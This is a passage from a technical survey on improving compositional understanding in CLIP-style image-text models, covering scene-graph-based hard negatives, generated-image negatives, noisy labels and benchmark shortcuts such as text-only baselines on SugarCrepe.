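In the caption "Black and white cows sit in a pile of yellow hay", a random swap of two adjectives may exchange "black" and "white", which leaves the meaning unchanged. The scene graph prevents this by showing that both attributes belong to the cows. Exchanging attributes between different objects gives "Black and yellow cows sit in a pile of white hay", and exchanging the two objects in the relation gives "Black and white hay sits in a pile of yellow cows". Both sentences are grammatical and differ in meaning from the original, though the second is absurd. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) similarly defines a hard negative as the caption of an edited scene, whereas a random shuffle of the words usually describes no scene.

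The swap is certain to change the meaning only if the two objects have different names and the relation is not symmetric, such as "next to". "A black cow and a white cow", for example, means the same thing after the swap. Huang and colleagues' published rule for relations does not exclude symmetric ones. A caption with a new meaning may still be true of the image. If a table and a chair are both made of brown wood, "a wooden table and a brown chair" remains true after the swap. *HNC* (2026) reduces this risk for spatial relations by checking the annotated positions of the objects before treating a caption as false.

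### Structure-CLIP

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 100,000 COCO pairs whose captions mention several objects, attributes and relations. An existing parser turns each caption into a graph, and the two swap rules produce the negative. Training adds to CLIP's ordinary batch loss a margin loss like CE-CLIP's, but with a fixed margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\max\big(0,\;\gamma-s(x_i,c_i)+s(x_i,c_i^-)\big)$$

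The paper calls the two scores distances, but the formula only works if they are similarities.

Structure-CLIP also feeds the graph to the judge through a "knowledge-enhanced encoder". This encoder writes every fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (cow, is, white), and combines the word vectors *w* of the three parts:

$$e=w_{\text{head}}+w_{\text{relation}}-w_{\text{tail}}$$

The minus sign gives "horse eats grass" a different vector from "grass eats horse". A six-layer transformer processes all the triples, and the judge adds the output, weighted by 0.2, to CLIP's caption vector. The judge therefore has to parse every prompt it scores, as well as the training captions.

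The ablation tests the parts separately on ARO's relation and attribute tasks. All the fine-tuned models in the table used the same filtered COCO data.

| Training | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuning without negatives | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Random swaps | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| Graph-guided swaps | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Knowledge encoder, no negatives | 65.7 | 68.8 |
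| Graph-guided swaps and knowledge encoder | 82.3 | 84.7 |

Random swaps provide more than half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing the swaps with a graph adds 3.9 points on attributes but only 1.3 on relations, and the knowledge encoder adds another 4.5 on attributes and 5.7 on relations. The 12.5-point lead over NegCLIP on attributes claimed in the abstract comes from a larger Structure-CLIP model. At equal CLIP size, the lead is 11.3 points on attributes and 3.7 on relations.

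The encoder probably does not help mainly by representing structure. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that replaced the minus sign with a plus, which gives a relation and its reversal the same vector. It still scored 83.3% on relations, so about three quarters of the encoder's gain there did not depend on encoding which object came first. The encoder also adds about 69 million parameters, and no control adds as many without the graph.

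The tests are also weak evidence, because they use the same two kinds of swap as the training. A language model that never sees the image can do equally well on them. OPT, one such model, scored 84.7% on relations in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, and *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that another, Vera, scored 82.6% on attributes. Huang and colleagues did little testing of general ability and report no classification results. Structure-CLIP found the right COCO caption for 55.6% of images, compared with 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues list Structure-CLIP among the methods that often weaken CLIP's general abilities.

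### Splitting a caption into smaller graphs

Structure-CLIP makes its negatives from whole captions. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Graph Space for Improved Vision-Language Compositionality*, instead break the caption's graph into pieces. If the whole caption is true of an image, each piece should be true as well, so one caption yields several correct texts of increasing complexity. Their judge, MosaiCLIP, parses the caption, extracts sub-graphs with one or two objects, and turns them into text with simple templates. "A black dog chasing a white cat" might give these pairs:

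| Sub-graph as text | Matched negative |
|---|---|
| black dog | green dog |
| dog chasing cat | cat chasing dog |
| black dog chasing white cat | white dog chasing black cat |

Negatives can also contain replacement words from lists of 1,594 objects, 524 attributes and 50 relations, or join a true piece to a random invented one. Each image gets up to three correct sub-graph texts and six wrong ones, plus one NegCLIP-style swap. If *P*(*i*) is the set of correct texts for image *i*, and *j* runs over every text in the batch, the loss for choosing texts is

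$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The paper's version sums the denominator over the number of images, which looks like a misprint, since the sum would then omit most of the negatives. The loss for choosing images uses only the correct texts, as in NegCLIP.

The denominator includes all of an image's correct texts. With three of them, the image's loss cannot fall below log 3, or 1.10, and it reaches that value only when all three score equally. Training therefore pushes the judge to score "black dog" as highly as the full description. DAC's bag loss can tolerate a few bad captions, but MosaiCLIP's loss gives every correct text the same weight, so if the parser extracts a false fact, the judge learns to accept it.

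Training starts with at most one correct and one wrong sub-graph per image and adds the rest later. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO and on samples of 100,000 pairs from two web collections, CC-12M and YFCC-15M. They added the web samples because COCO shares photographs with Visual Genome, the source of several compositional tests. The table gives accuracy on ARO.

| Training data | Test | No negatives | NegCLIP | MosaiCLIP |
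|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Relations | 58.9 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| COCO | Attributes | 65.3 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| CC-12M sample | Relations | 58.1 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| CC-12M sample | Attributes | 63.3 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| YFCC-15M sample | Relations | 51.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |
| YFCC-15M sample | Attributes | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.9 |

On relations, MosaiCLIP's lead over NegCLIP grows from 1 point on COCO's clean captions to 16.5 on YFCC's messy ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that noisy captions often contain usable fragments, which the sub-graphs pick out. Much of the benefit may therefore come from cleaning up the captions rather than more precise swaps. MosaiCLIP also did better on CREPE, a test that includes combinations of concepts absent from the original training data. With the CC-12M sample, it chose the right caption for such combinations 72.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for NegCLIP.

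Some features of the comparison favour MosaiCLIP. Its replacement words come from Visual Genome, as do ARO's relation and attribute questions, and Singh and colleagues tuned its settings on a tenth of those questions. It also trains on several times as many altered texts per image as NegCLIP, and Singh and colleagues did not test NegCLIP with more. They did give NegCLIP more computation through larger batches, but its accuracy on relations fell from 68.9% to 62.5% as the batch grew from 512 to 4,096.

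The ablation shows which sub-graphs matter but does not isolate the effect of the negatives. On the CC-12M sample, removing the groups of texts with two objects lowered accuracy to 68.8% on relations and 64.9% on attributes, slightly below NegCLIP, so pairs such as "black dog" and "green dog" add nothing by themselves on these tests. But each removal drops both the correct texts of that kind and their negatives, so the gain could come from either.

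Most of the improvement is in the text encoder. When Singh and colleagues trained only that encoder, MosaiCLIP beat NegCLIP by 3.7 points on relations and 6.9 on attributes, compared with 0.0 and 1.8 when they trained only the image encoder. A better text encoder helps a search only where the images already have different vectors.

The effect on general performance depends on whether training starts from a pretrained model. Fine-tuning CLIP on CC3M lowered its average accuracy on 21 classification tasks from 56.4% to 53.5%, although averaging the image encoder's old and new weights brought it back to 55.9%. When Singh and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on YFCC-15M, their method averaged 29.1% retrieval accuracy, compared with 23.5% for CLIP.

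### Teaching the image encoder to predict the graph

Structure-CLIP and MosaiCLIP take their graphs from captions, so the graphs contain only what the captions mention. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson et al., 2023) uses graphs that people made from the images. The graphs come from Visual Genome, which has 108,077 annotated images with an average of 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relations each. The method, SGVL, generates captions from these graphs and makes negatives by swapping or replacing attributes and relations. It reverses a relation only if that relation is on a hand-made list of asymmetric relations.

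SGVL also trains the image encoder to predict the graph. Such an encoder normally represents an image as a set of vectors, one for each small patch. SGVL adds further vectors, called scene-graph tokens, which exchange information with the patches. An object token predicts where an object is and the text vector of a phrase such as "black dog", while a relationship token does the same for a phrase such as "dog chasing cat". The training procedure matches these predictions to the annotated facts and penalises the differences:

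$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}+\lambda_{1}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+\lambda_{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}$$

The pair loss is much the same as SVLC's. Each batch also includes ordinary web pairs from LAION to preserve the judge's general abilities.

Herzig and colleagues tested each part on BLIP using Winoground's 400 cases. The text score is the share of cases in which the judge picks the right caption for both images, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions. Random guessing gives 25% on either score.

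| Version of BLIP | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Visual Genome's own captions | 40.0 | 20.5 |
| Captions written from graphs | 40.3 | 20.5 |
| Graph captions and graph negatives | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| Graph captions, negatives and tokens (SGVL) | 42.8 | 27.3 |
| SGVL with random graphs | 37.8 | 18.7 |
| Similar negatives made from web captions | 43.0 | 18.5 |
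| NegCLIP's method applied to BLIP | 42.5 | 24.0 |

The image score is more relevant to a search. Graph negatives raised it by 5 points and the tokens by another 1.8, while similar negatives made from web captions lowered it slightly. Herzig and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the graphs' structured information. The result with random graphs confirms that the content of the graphs matters. But the comparison with web captions also involved different photographs and less careful descriptions. NegCLIP's method, which used no graphs, reached 24.0%, only six cases fewer than the graph negatives without tokens. Good captions and ordinary swaps may therefore achieve most of what the graph negatives do, with the image-side training adding a little more.

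SGVL raised CLIP's image score from 10.5% to 14.0%, still well below chance, while its average on the 21 classification tasks fell from 56.4% to 54.3%.

### Errors and gaps in the graphs

All of these methods depend on graphs that are often wrong. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *FACTUAL*, describe parsers that treat "without leaves" as a mention of leaves because they rely on the phrase's grammar rather than its meaning. They manually checked graphs from SPICE, a widely used parser, and found that 49% were complete and 57% were correct. They did not test the parser that Structure-CLIP and MosaiCLIP use, so its error rate may be higher or lower.

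Human annotation is not reliable either. Of 100 Visual Genome graphs that Li and colleagues checked against the caption and image, 37% were complete and 29% correct. Annotators disagree, for instance, on whether a "stone wall" is one object or a wall with the attribute "stone". Li and colleagues therefore had 25 annotators produce new graphs under stricter rules and three experts check them. A parser trained on the resulting 40,369 examples produced graphs that were 92% complete and 93% correct, but the share that matched the reference exactly fell from 80% to 42% for longer captions. Descriptions of several sentences are harder still. *DiscoSG* (2025) points out that parsing each sentence separately and merging the graphs loses the links between sentences, and it trains a small model to correct a flawed first graph step by step.

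The judge also gets no training on relations that the parser misses, because there is nothing to reverse. Visual Genome contains about 40,000 names for relations, but Herzig and colleagues checked only the 300 most common for asymmetry, and MosaiCLIP draws its replacements from a list of 50. Better annotation would help with some of this, but it is expensive. Visual Genome is about a thousand times smaller than the collections used to train large image–text models, and SGVL's results were still improving as Herzig and colleagues added more Visual Genome graphs.

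More recent work uses scene graphs in other ways. *SceneAlign* (2026) trains models that reason in text about an image to prefer reasoning that follows the true graph over reasoning that follows an altered one. Gandhi and colleagues build test captions from 5,000 Visual Genome graphs, combining the same objects, attributes and relations at different levels of complexity. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) trains on individual concepts instead of hard negatives, to improve composition without weakening CLIP's general abilities.

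## Adding generated images as negatives

Most of the methods described so far alter only the captions, so they train a judge to choose between texts for one image. But in a search, the judge must choose between images for one text. Training it to do this directly requires wrong images that are as close to the right image as the wrong captions are to the right caption. Photographs that similar are rare, so several groups have generated the wrong images with text-to-image models.

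### Choosing a caption and choosing an image

Suppose a judge scores two images against their two captions. The scores are invented.

| Image | "a red cup on a blue table" | "a blue cup on a red table" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup, blue table | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Blue cup, red table | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so a loss that compares captions within a row has no ranking error to correct. But for the prompt "a red cup on a blue table", the wrong image scores higher, 0.32 to 0.30, so best-of-*n* would return it. NegCLIP's column-wise loss does not help much with this error, because the image of the blue cup on the red table never enters the batch.

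Training on captions can still help somewhat with images. If both rows are right, the two correct scores add up to more than the two wrong ones (here 0.66 to 0.57). That could not happen if both columns were wrong, so at least one of the two prompts gets the right image.

In *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* (2024), Rösch, Oswald and colleagues measured how much training on wrong captions helps a judge choose between images. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding wrong captions that replaced a word for an object, a colour or a size, but no wrong images. For their test, InpaintCOCO, annotators used an image generator to change one object in each of 1,260 photographs, for example turning a red fire hydrant yellow, and wrote a caption for the new image. A judge passes a case if it picks the right image for both captions, which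 guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of cases passed after three epochs of training.

| Change | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no negatives | One wrong caption per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Colour | 62 | 83 | 90 |
| Size | 26 | 30 | 60 |

Training with wrong captions doubled the score for size but raised the score for objects by only one point. Caption negatives can therefore teach a judge something about choosing images. But many of these edits add something that the original photograph lacked, such as the colour yellow, and a judge can pass those cases by recognising the colour without checking which object has it.

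### TripletCLIP

TripletCLIP, by Patel and colleagues, generates an image for every wrong caption. It starts from web image–caption pairs in CC3M and CC12M whose captions a language model has rewritten as proper sentences. Mistral-7B writes a wrong version of each caption, such as "large peony in the greenhouse" for "small peony in the garden", and SDXL-turbo, a fast text-to-image model, generates an image of it from scratch. Generating 13 million images took two days on 30 graphics cards. Each training example therefore has a real image *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with its caption *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a generated image *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup> with the wrong caption *c*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>.

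The triplet contrastive loss applies NegCLIP's loss twice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NegCLIP}}(x,c;\,c^-)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NegCLIP}}(x^-,c^-;\,c)$$

The brackets list the images, their own captions and the captions that serve as negatives. On the second application the captions trade places, so the generated image has to score higher with the caption that was wrong for the real one:

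$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_i^-,c_i^-)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i^-,c_j^-)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(x_i^-,c_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x_i^-,c_i^-)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j^-,c_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

NegCLIP uses a wrong caption such as "a blue horse" only as a negative. Here the judge also gets an image of what the caption describes. The left-hand term of the loss compares captions for one image, and the right-hand term compares generated images only with other generated images. The loss likewise compares real images only with other real images. It never compares a real image with its generated counterpart for the same caption, although a search depends on that kind of comparison.

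Patel and colleagues trained small models from scratch and compared them with LaCLIP, CLIP trained on the rewritten captions without negatives. On SugarCrepe, TripletCLIP beat LaCLIP by 9.4 points and NegCLIP by 6.3 when trained on CC3M. With CC12M, the margins were 10.9 and 6.5 points. The table gives the CC12M results in percent. The row for wrong captions alone uses Mistral's captions without the generated images.

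| Training | Replaced word | Swapped words | Added detail | All seven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCLIP | 66.4 | 55.6 | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| NegCLIP | 70.1 | 64.4 | 68.4 | 68.0 |
| Mistral's wrong captions alone | 79.1 | 63.6 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| TripletCLIP | 81.3 | 64.1 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

The captions account for 9.4 of the 10.9 points TripletCLIP gains over LaCLIP, and the images for 1.5. TripletCLIP is no better than NegCLIP on swapped words, which test binding most directly. But SugarCrepe only tests the choice between captions, so it may not measure all that the images contribute.

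In the CC3M ablation, adding wrong images to the wrong captions improved retrieval and ImageNet accuracy more than SugarCrepe accuracy. On SugarCrepe, wrong images alone gave a 2.2-point improvement over LaCLIP, and using both kinds of negative gave a 1.8-point improvement over wrong captions alone. With both kinds, average retrieval accuracy doubled from 8.2% to 16.4% and ImageNet accuracy rose from 3.8% to 7.3%, while either kind alone had little effect on these two measures. The generated images also add 2.6 million new correct pairs, and this extra variety may explain the improvement better than their use as negatives does.

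Patel and colleagues also tested both directions on 50,000 of their own real and generated pairs. The share of cases with the right caption for both images rose from 53% for the baseline to 92%, and the share with the right image for both captions rose from 30% to 67%. Training both rows therefore seems to improve the columns, at least for images from the same generator. On Winoground's photographs, however, TripletCLIP did no better than LaCLIP. It matched everything correctly in 4.25% of cases with either training set, compared with 6.00% and 6.25% for LaCLIP. The difference is seven or eight cases out of 400, so it may be noise.

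TripletCLIP's advantage was smaller when training started from pretrained CLIP. It scored 82.5% on SugarCrepe, compared with 80.6% for NegCLIP and 86.4% for DAC, which uses no generated images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 45.9%, down from CLIP's 63.3%, but plain fine-tuning also lowered accuracy, to 50.0%.

A further experiment froze one pretrained encoder and trained the other from scratch. TripletCLIP scored higher than LaCLIP on SugarCrepe when the image encoder was trained (69.2% against 58.9%), but slightly lower when the text encoder was trained (62.3% against 63.7%). With caption negatives, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that most of the improvement was in the text encoder. Both results make sense if generated images give the image encoder similar scenes to separate, which altered captions cannot do. But the image encoder could also separate the real and generated images by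 detecting which one is a photograph.

### Changing one thing in the picture

An image generated from scratch differs from the original in many ways that the caption doesn't mention. Patel and colleagues found that DINO, an image encoder trained without text, could easily tell their real images from the generated ones. Several other methods therefore try to make minimal pairs, in which only one fact about the image changes.

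*Enhancing Multimodal Compositional Reasoning of Visual Language Models with Generative Negative Mining* (Sahin, Li and colleagues) edits real photographs by inpainting, which replaces one region of an image and leaves the rest untouched. A tagging model lists the objects in a COCO photograph, and a segmentation model outlines each one. ChatGPT then proposes a substitute object, worded once as a prompt for the image generator ("a majestic bald eagle") and once for the new caption ("bald eagle"). Stable Diffusion redraws the outlined region. The procedure started from 12,656 photographs, with about three objects each and four variants per object, and kept 82,010 image–caption pairs after filtering. Ordinary COCO pairs fill half of each training batch to limit the effect of bad generated images.

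On Winoground, the retrained judge chose the right caption for both images in 34.3% of cases, compared with 30.8% for CLIP, and the right image for both captions in 12.5%, compared with 11.0%. A control fine-tuned on COCO alone also reached 12.5% when choosing images, so the inpainted pairs improved only the choice of captions. The method is also poorly suited to relations, because it replaces one object at a time and cannot swap who does what. Accuracy on VL-Checklist relations fell from 58.2% to 53.8%.

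Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, generate both images. A language model replaces one noun in a COCO caption, and Stable Diffusion draws the two captions with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the first image's attention maps so that the second keeps its layout. This often fails, so the procedure makes 100 image pairs per caption pair, discards those with a CLIP score below 0.2 for either image, and keeps the one with the highest directional similarity:

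$$\frac{\big(g(c^-)-g(c)\big)\cdot\big(f(x^-)-f(x)\big)}{\lVert g(c^-)-g(c)\rVert\,\lVert f(x^-)-f(x)\rVert}$$

This score is high when the image vector changes in the same direction as the caption vector. With vectors of length one, the numerator is the total score of the two correct pairings minus that of the two wrong ones. So the procedure favours image pairs that CLIP already tells apart, which are probably not the ones it most needs for training. The procedure kept 17,410 of 24,508 caption pairs. Because only nouns change, the data contain no examples of swapped attributes or roles.

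In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) change objects and attributes by inpainting COCO photographs, counts by erasing objects from generated scenes, and spatial relations by cutting out two objects and swapping their positions. They train on 64,392 samples with the ordinary CLIP loss, putting the original and edited image–caption pairs in the same batch. Unlike TripletCLIP's loss, this trains the judge to match every caption to its own image rather than the near miss. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which a judge picked the right image for both captions, where guessing would give 25%.

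| Change | CLIP | NegCLIP | VisMin-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.6 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| Attribute | 69.7 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Count | 30.6 | 57.7 | 80.0 |
| Spatial relation | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The generated images helped most with counting and not at all with spatial relations, on which people scored 92.8%. If a judge gives "a cup to the right of a plate" and "a plate to the right of a cup" nearly the same vector, the same image scores higher for both captions and the judge fails almost every case. Awal and colleagues also fine-tuned Idefics2, an eight-billion-parameter model that processes images and text together, and its score on spatial relations rose from 18.8% to 76.0%. The data therefore contained usable information about spatial relations that the two-encoder judge failed to learn. But part of the gain is probably specific to images made this way, because Idefics2 improved only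 from 68.0% to 74.4% on What'sUp, a spatial test with real photographs.

### Both directions in one test: BiVLC

VisMin's test images come from the same procedure as its training images. *BIVLC*, by Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, builds a larger test from SugarCrepe, whose 7,512 cases each pair a COCO photograph with a true and a wrong caption. SDXL-DPO, a text-to-image model tuned to human preferences, generated four images for each wrong caption, and annotators chose the best or rejected all four. In a second round, annotators saw the true caption with both images and removed the case if the generated image fitted that caption at least as well as the photograph. This left 2,933 cases, each with two images and two captions.

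Each case has four questions: which caption fits each image, and which image fits each caption. Scoring is the same as Winoground's, so random guessing would get both captions right in 25% of cases, both images in 25%, and all four answers in 16.7%. Annotators answered the questions for 500 cases to provide the human figures.

| Judge | SugarCrepe | Both captions | Both images | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
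| Humans | 98.9 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CLIP | 76.6 | 75.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 84.7 | 82.8 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| NegCLIP | 85.6 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| Sahin and colleagues | 81.8 | 81.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Text | 93.4 | 78.2 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Img | 89.4 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| VQAScore, 11 billion parameters | 93.7 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 76.5 |

People were slightly better at choosing images than captions, while every judge in the table was worse. Miranda and colleagues used a language model to generate TROHN-Text, a set of 3.7 million wrong captions. The judge trained on it scored nearly nine points higher on SugarCrepe than CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives, but 1.7 points lower at choosing images. NegCLIP, also trained on wrong captions, scored 1.9 points lower than the same COCO model at choosing images. A high SugarCrepe score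 is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge chooses images.

To build TROHN-Img, Miranda and colleagues kept 296,070 of the more plausible wrong captions and used SDXL-DPO to generate one image for each. They put the original and generated image–caption pairs in the same batch, as VisMin does. This raised the judge's score for choosing the right image by 8 points over the COCO control, but left it 21 points below people. The test, BiVLC, is also favourable to this judge, because the training images come from the same generator as BiVLC's and the wrong captions come from the same prompt templates as SugarCrepe's. On Winoground, Miranda and colleagues report only modest improvements.

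The TROHN-Img judge did much worse when the captions differed by swapped words than when they differed by a replaced word. It chose both images correctly in 32.0% of swap cases and 79.2% of replacement cases. The COCO control got 25.1% on swaps, which is the level of guessing. Most of the judge's ability to choose images is therefore in telling which things are present. VQAScore, which combines an image encoder with a large language model, got 66.3% on swaps, so the weakness is not inherent in the test.

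NegCLIP also seems to favour generated images whatever the caption, as if part of its score depended on the image alone. When the two image questions are scored separately, it picked the real photograph over the generated image 70% of the time given the true caption, but picked the generated image 91% of the time given the wrong caption. TROHN-Img scored 81% and 90%, so its gain in choosing images comes partly from reducing this preference, which would also make it more useful as a judge of generated images.

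### Wrong labels

All these methods treat a generated image as a correct illustration of its caption, but text-to-image models make compositional errors themselves. If the generator is given "a blue cup on a red table" and draws a red cup on a blue table, training raises the judge's score for a mismatched image and caption. Such errors are likely to be most frequent for the swaps and relations that matter most for training the judge.

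| Images | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | A model answered five questions per image | 76% of answers agreed with the caption |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | Annotators chose the fitting caption | 73% of images matched their own caption |
| VisMin | A model's answers, then annotators | Model filter removed 75%; 26% passed the first human check |
| BiVLC | Annotators, in two rounds | 61% of cases removed |

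These figures measure different things. VisMin's first human check also required images to look natural, and most that failed did not. In COCO-Counterfactuals, the match rate was 79% for images of the original caption but 67% for images of the altered one, perhaps because the second image had to keep the first one's layout. Rösch and colleagues considered automatic inpainting too unreliable for a test set, so they had people supervise every edit.

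Miranda and colleagues take BiVLC's 61% as an estimate of the noise in TROHN-Img and suggest that this noise limits their judge's performance. The 61% includes the 28% of original cases in which none of the four images fitted the wrong caption, and another 33% in which the chosen image was ambiguous because it also fitted the true caption. Ambiguity is especially common when the wrong caption only adds a detail. For example, a picture of a teddy bear with a floral pattern is still a picture of a teddy bear. Even a perfect generator would produce such images, and using them as negatives teaches the judge to reject correct matches.

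There is some evidence that wrong labels do little harm. Le and colleagues removed every pair that annotators had not matched correctly, about 27% of the data, and found a negligible effect on the trained judge. But they altered only nouns and measured ordinary retrieval, so their result may not hold for binding. Patel and colleagues scored 66.1% on SugarCrepe when they trained on 1.4 million pairs selected by CLIP score, and 63.5% when they trained on 2.6 million unfiltered pairs. However, the filtered pairs came from CC12M and the unfiltered ones from CC3M, so the source of the data may explain the difference.

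### Generated images as a cue

A judge may also learn to recognise that an image is generated instead of what it shows. If a language model writes every wrong caption and a generator makes every image of one, the judge can lower its loss by matching machine-written text to machine-made pictures, without understanding composition. Patel and colleagues partly attribute the 92% on their own data to spurious correlations of this kind. On the same data, their judge trained on Mistral's captions without generated images found the right caption for both images in only 36.5% of cases, compared with 53% for the baseline. It had probably learned to score captions in Mistral's style low, even when they were correct.

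Miranda and colleagues tested for this cue. They froze CLIP's encoders and trained a classifier on each to separate natural from synthetic material. The image classifier labelled all of BiVLC's images correctly, and the text classifier 57% of its captions. When they matched images and captions using only these labels, they got both captions right in 67% of cases, against 25% expected from guessing, but both images right in only 20%. With the TROHN-Img judge's encoders, these figures were 75% and 26%. The cue alone therefore cannot explain that judge's 71.8% on images, though it could still contribute to the judge's results, particularly its choice of captions.

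One way to weaken the cue is to use generated images as correct examples too. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (Li and Li, 2025) uses a language model to write a paraphrase and a wrong version of each caption, then generates an image for each, so a generated image is sometimes the right match for the original caption. The method also feeds features of the real photograph into the generator and transfers the photograph's style to the result, so that the two look more alike.

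Their method, SPARCL, tries to deal with wrong labels during training. Let *d* be the score of a supposedly correct pair minus that of a supposedly wrong one. The loss is max(0, *m* − *d*), with a margin *m* that depends on *d*:

$$m=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d<\beta\\[2pt] \left(1+\gamma\,\dfrac{m_0-d}{m_0-\beta}\right)m_0 & \text{if } \beta\le d\le m_0\\[6pt] m_0 & \text{if } d>m_0\end{cases}$$

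Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the base margin, γ sets how much weight harder comparisons get, and β is a negative cutoff. Between β and *m*<sub>0</sub>, a smaller lead gets a larger margin. The loss is zero above *m*<sub>0</sub>, because the pair is already well separated, and below β, on the assumption that the label is wrong if the judge's scores contradict it so strongly.

SPARCL improved CLIP by more than 7 points on SugarCrepe and more than 5 on VL-Checklist, beating earlier methods by about 2 and 1 points respectively, though both tests only require choosing between captions. A large negative *d* can mean either that the generator drew the wrong thing or that the image is correct and the judge is badly mistaken. The loss cannot distinguish the two, so with the cutoff it also ignores the judge's most confident errors.

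## Checking the retrained judge on fixed tests

A retrained judge can do well on a compositional benchmark without having learned much about composition. Searching for the judge's errors would expose some of these cases, but generating and inspecting thousands of images takes a lot of work. Three checks on fixed tests take less work and can come first: whether a model can pass the benchmark without seeing the images, whether the judge accepts harmless changes to a caption, and how much general ability the judge lost in retraining.

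### Passing without the images

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, who built *SugarCrepe*, first tested two text-only models on ten tasks from older benchmarks. Vera scores how plausible a statement is, and a grammar model scores how well formed it is. For each question, they took the caption with the higher score as the answer. On nine of the ten tasks, one of these text-only models beat all 17 CLIP models tested. The table gives accuracy in percent on the seven tasks from ARO and VL-Checklist.

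| Task | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 62 | 60 | 54 |
| ARO, attributes | 83 | 58 | 63 |
| ARO, COCO Order | 60 | 74 | 45 |
| ARO, Flickr30k Order | 64 | 76 | 52 |
| VL-Checklist, objects | 82 | 58 | 88 |
| VL-Checklist, attributes | 74 | 52 | 70 |
| VL-Checklist, relations | 86 | 69 | 77 |

People wrote the correct captions, while programs produced the wrong ones by rule, so the odd-sounding caption is usually the wrong one. VL-Checklist, for example, includes the wrong caption "Sheep is hardwood". On ARO attributes, where NegCLIP's gain looked solid, Vera scores 12 points higher than NegCLIP from the captions alone. A judge could therefore gain a great deal on this task by learning what captions normally sound like, though Vera's score does not prove that NegCLIP does this.

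Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the wrong captions in three stages. First, ChatGPT rewrote captions of COCO photographs, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older rules had produced a caption in which the fence stood behind the woman and looked at the elephant. ChatGPT instead put the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. Second, people compared each new caption with its photograph and discarded those that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in a caption about a man and a child on a sofa may leave it true.

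The third stage, adversarial refinement, removes whatever advantage the two text-only models still have. For each candidate question *i*, it computes how much each model *M*<sub>*k*</sub> prefers the true caption:

$$g_i^{(k)}=M_k(c_i)-M_k(c_i^-),\qquad k=1,2$$

The two values place the question in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. The procedure divides the square into 100 × 100 cells and pairs each cell with its mirror image across the centre. It then drops questions at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both hold the same number. For example, if one cell has 30 questions in which the true caption is slightly more plausible and grammatical, and the mirror cell has 10 in which the wrong caption is slightly more plausible and grammatical, the procedure drops 20 of the 30.

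On the remaining questions, Vera scored between 49% and 50% on every type of change, and the grammar model scored 50%. The way the test was built guarantees these scores, so they are not evidence that the captions are free of other cues.

To find out how much of NegCLIP's improvement depended on the old cues, Hsieh and colleagues also recreated the older kinds of question with COCO captions and two choices each, so the old-style questions differ from the new ones mainly in how the wrong captions were made. The researchers tested the original NegCLIP and versions they fine-tuned on a single type of negative.

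| Judge | Replaced, old style | Replaced, new | Swapped, old style | Swapped, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, no negatives | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP, original | 85.7 | 85.4 | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| NegCLIP, replacements only | 94.5 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 74.9 |
| NegCLIP, swaps only | 82.9 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| Humans | 95.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

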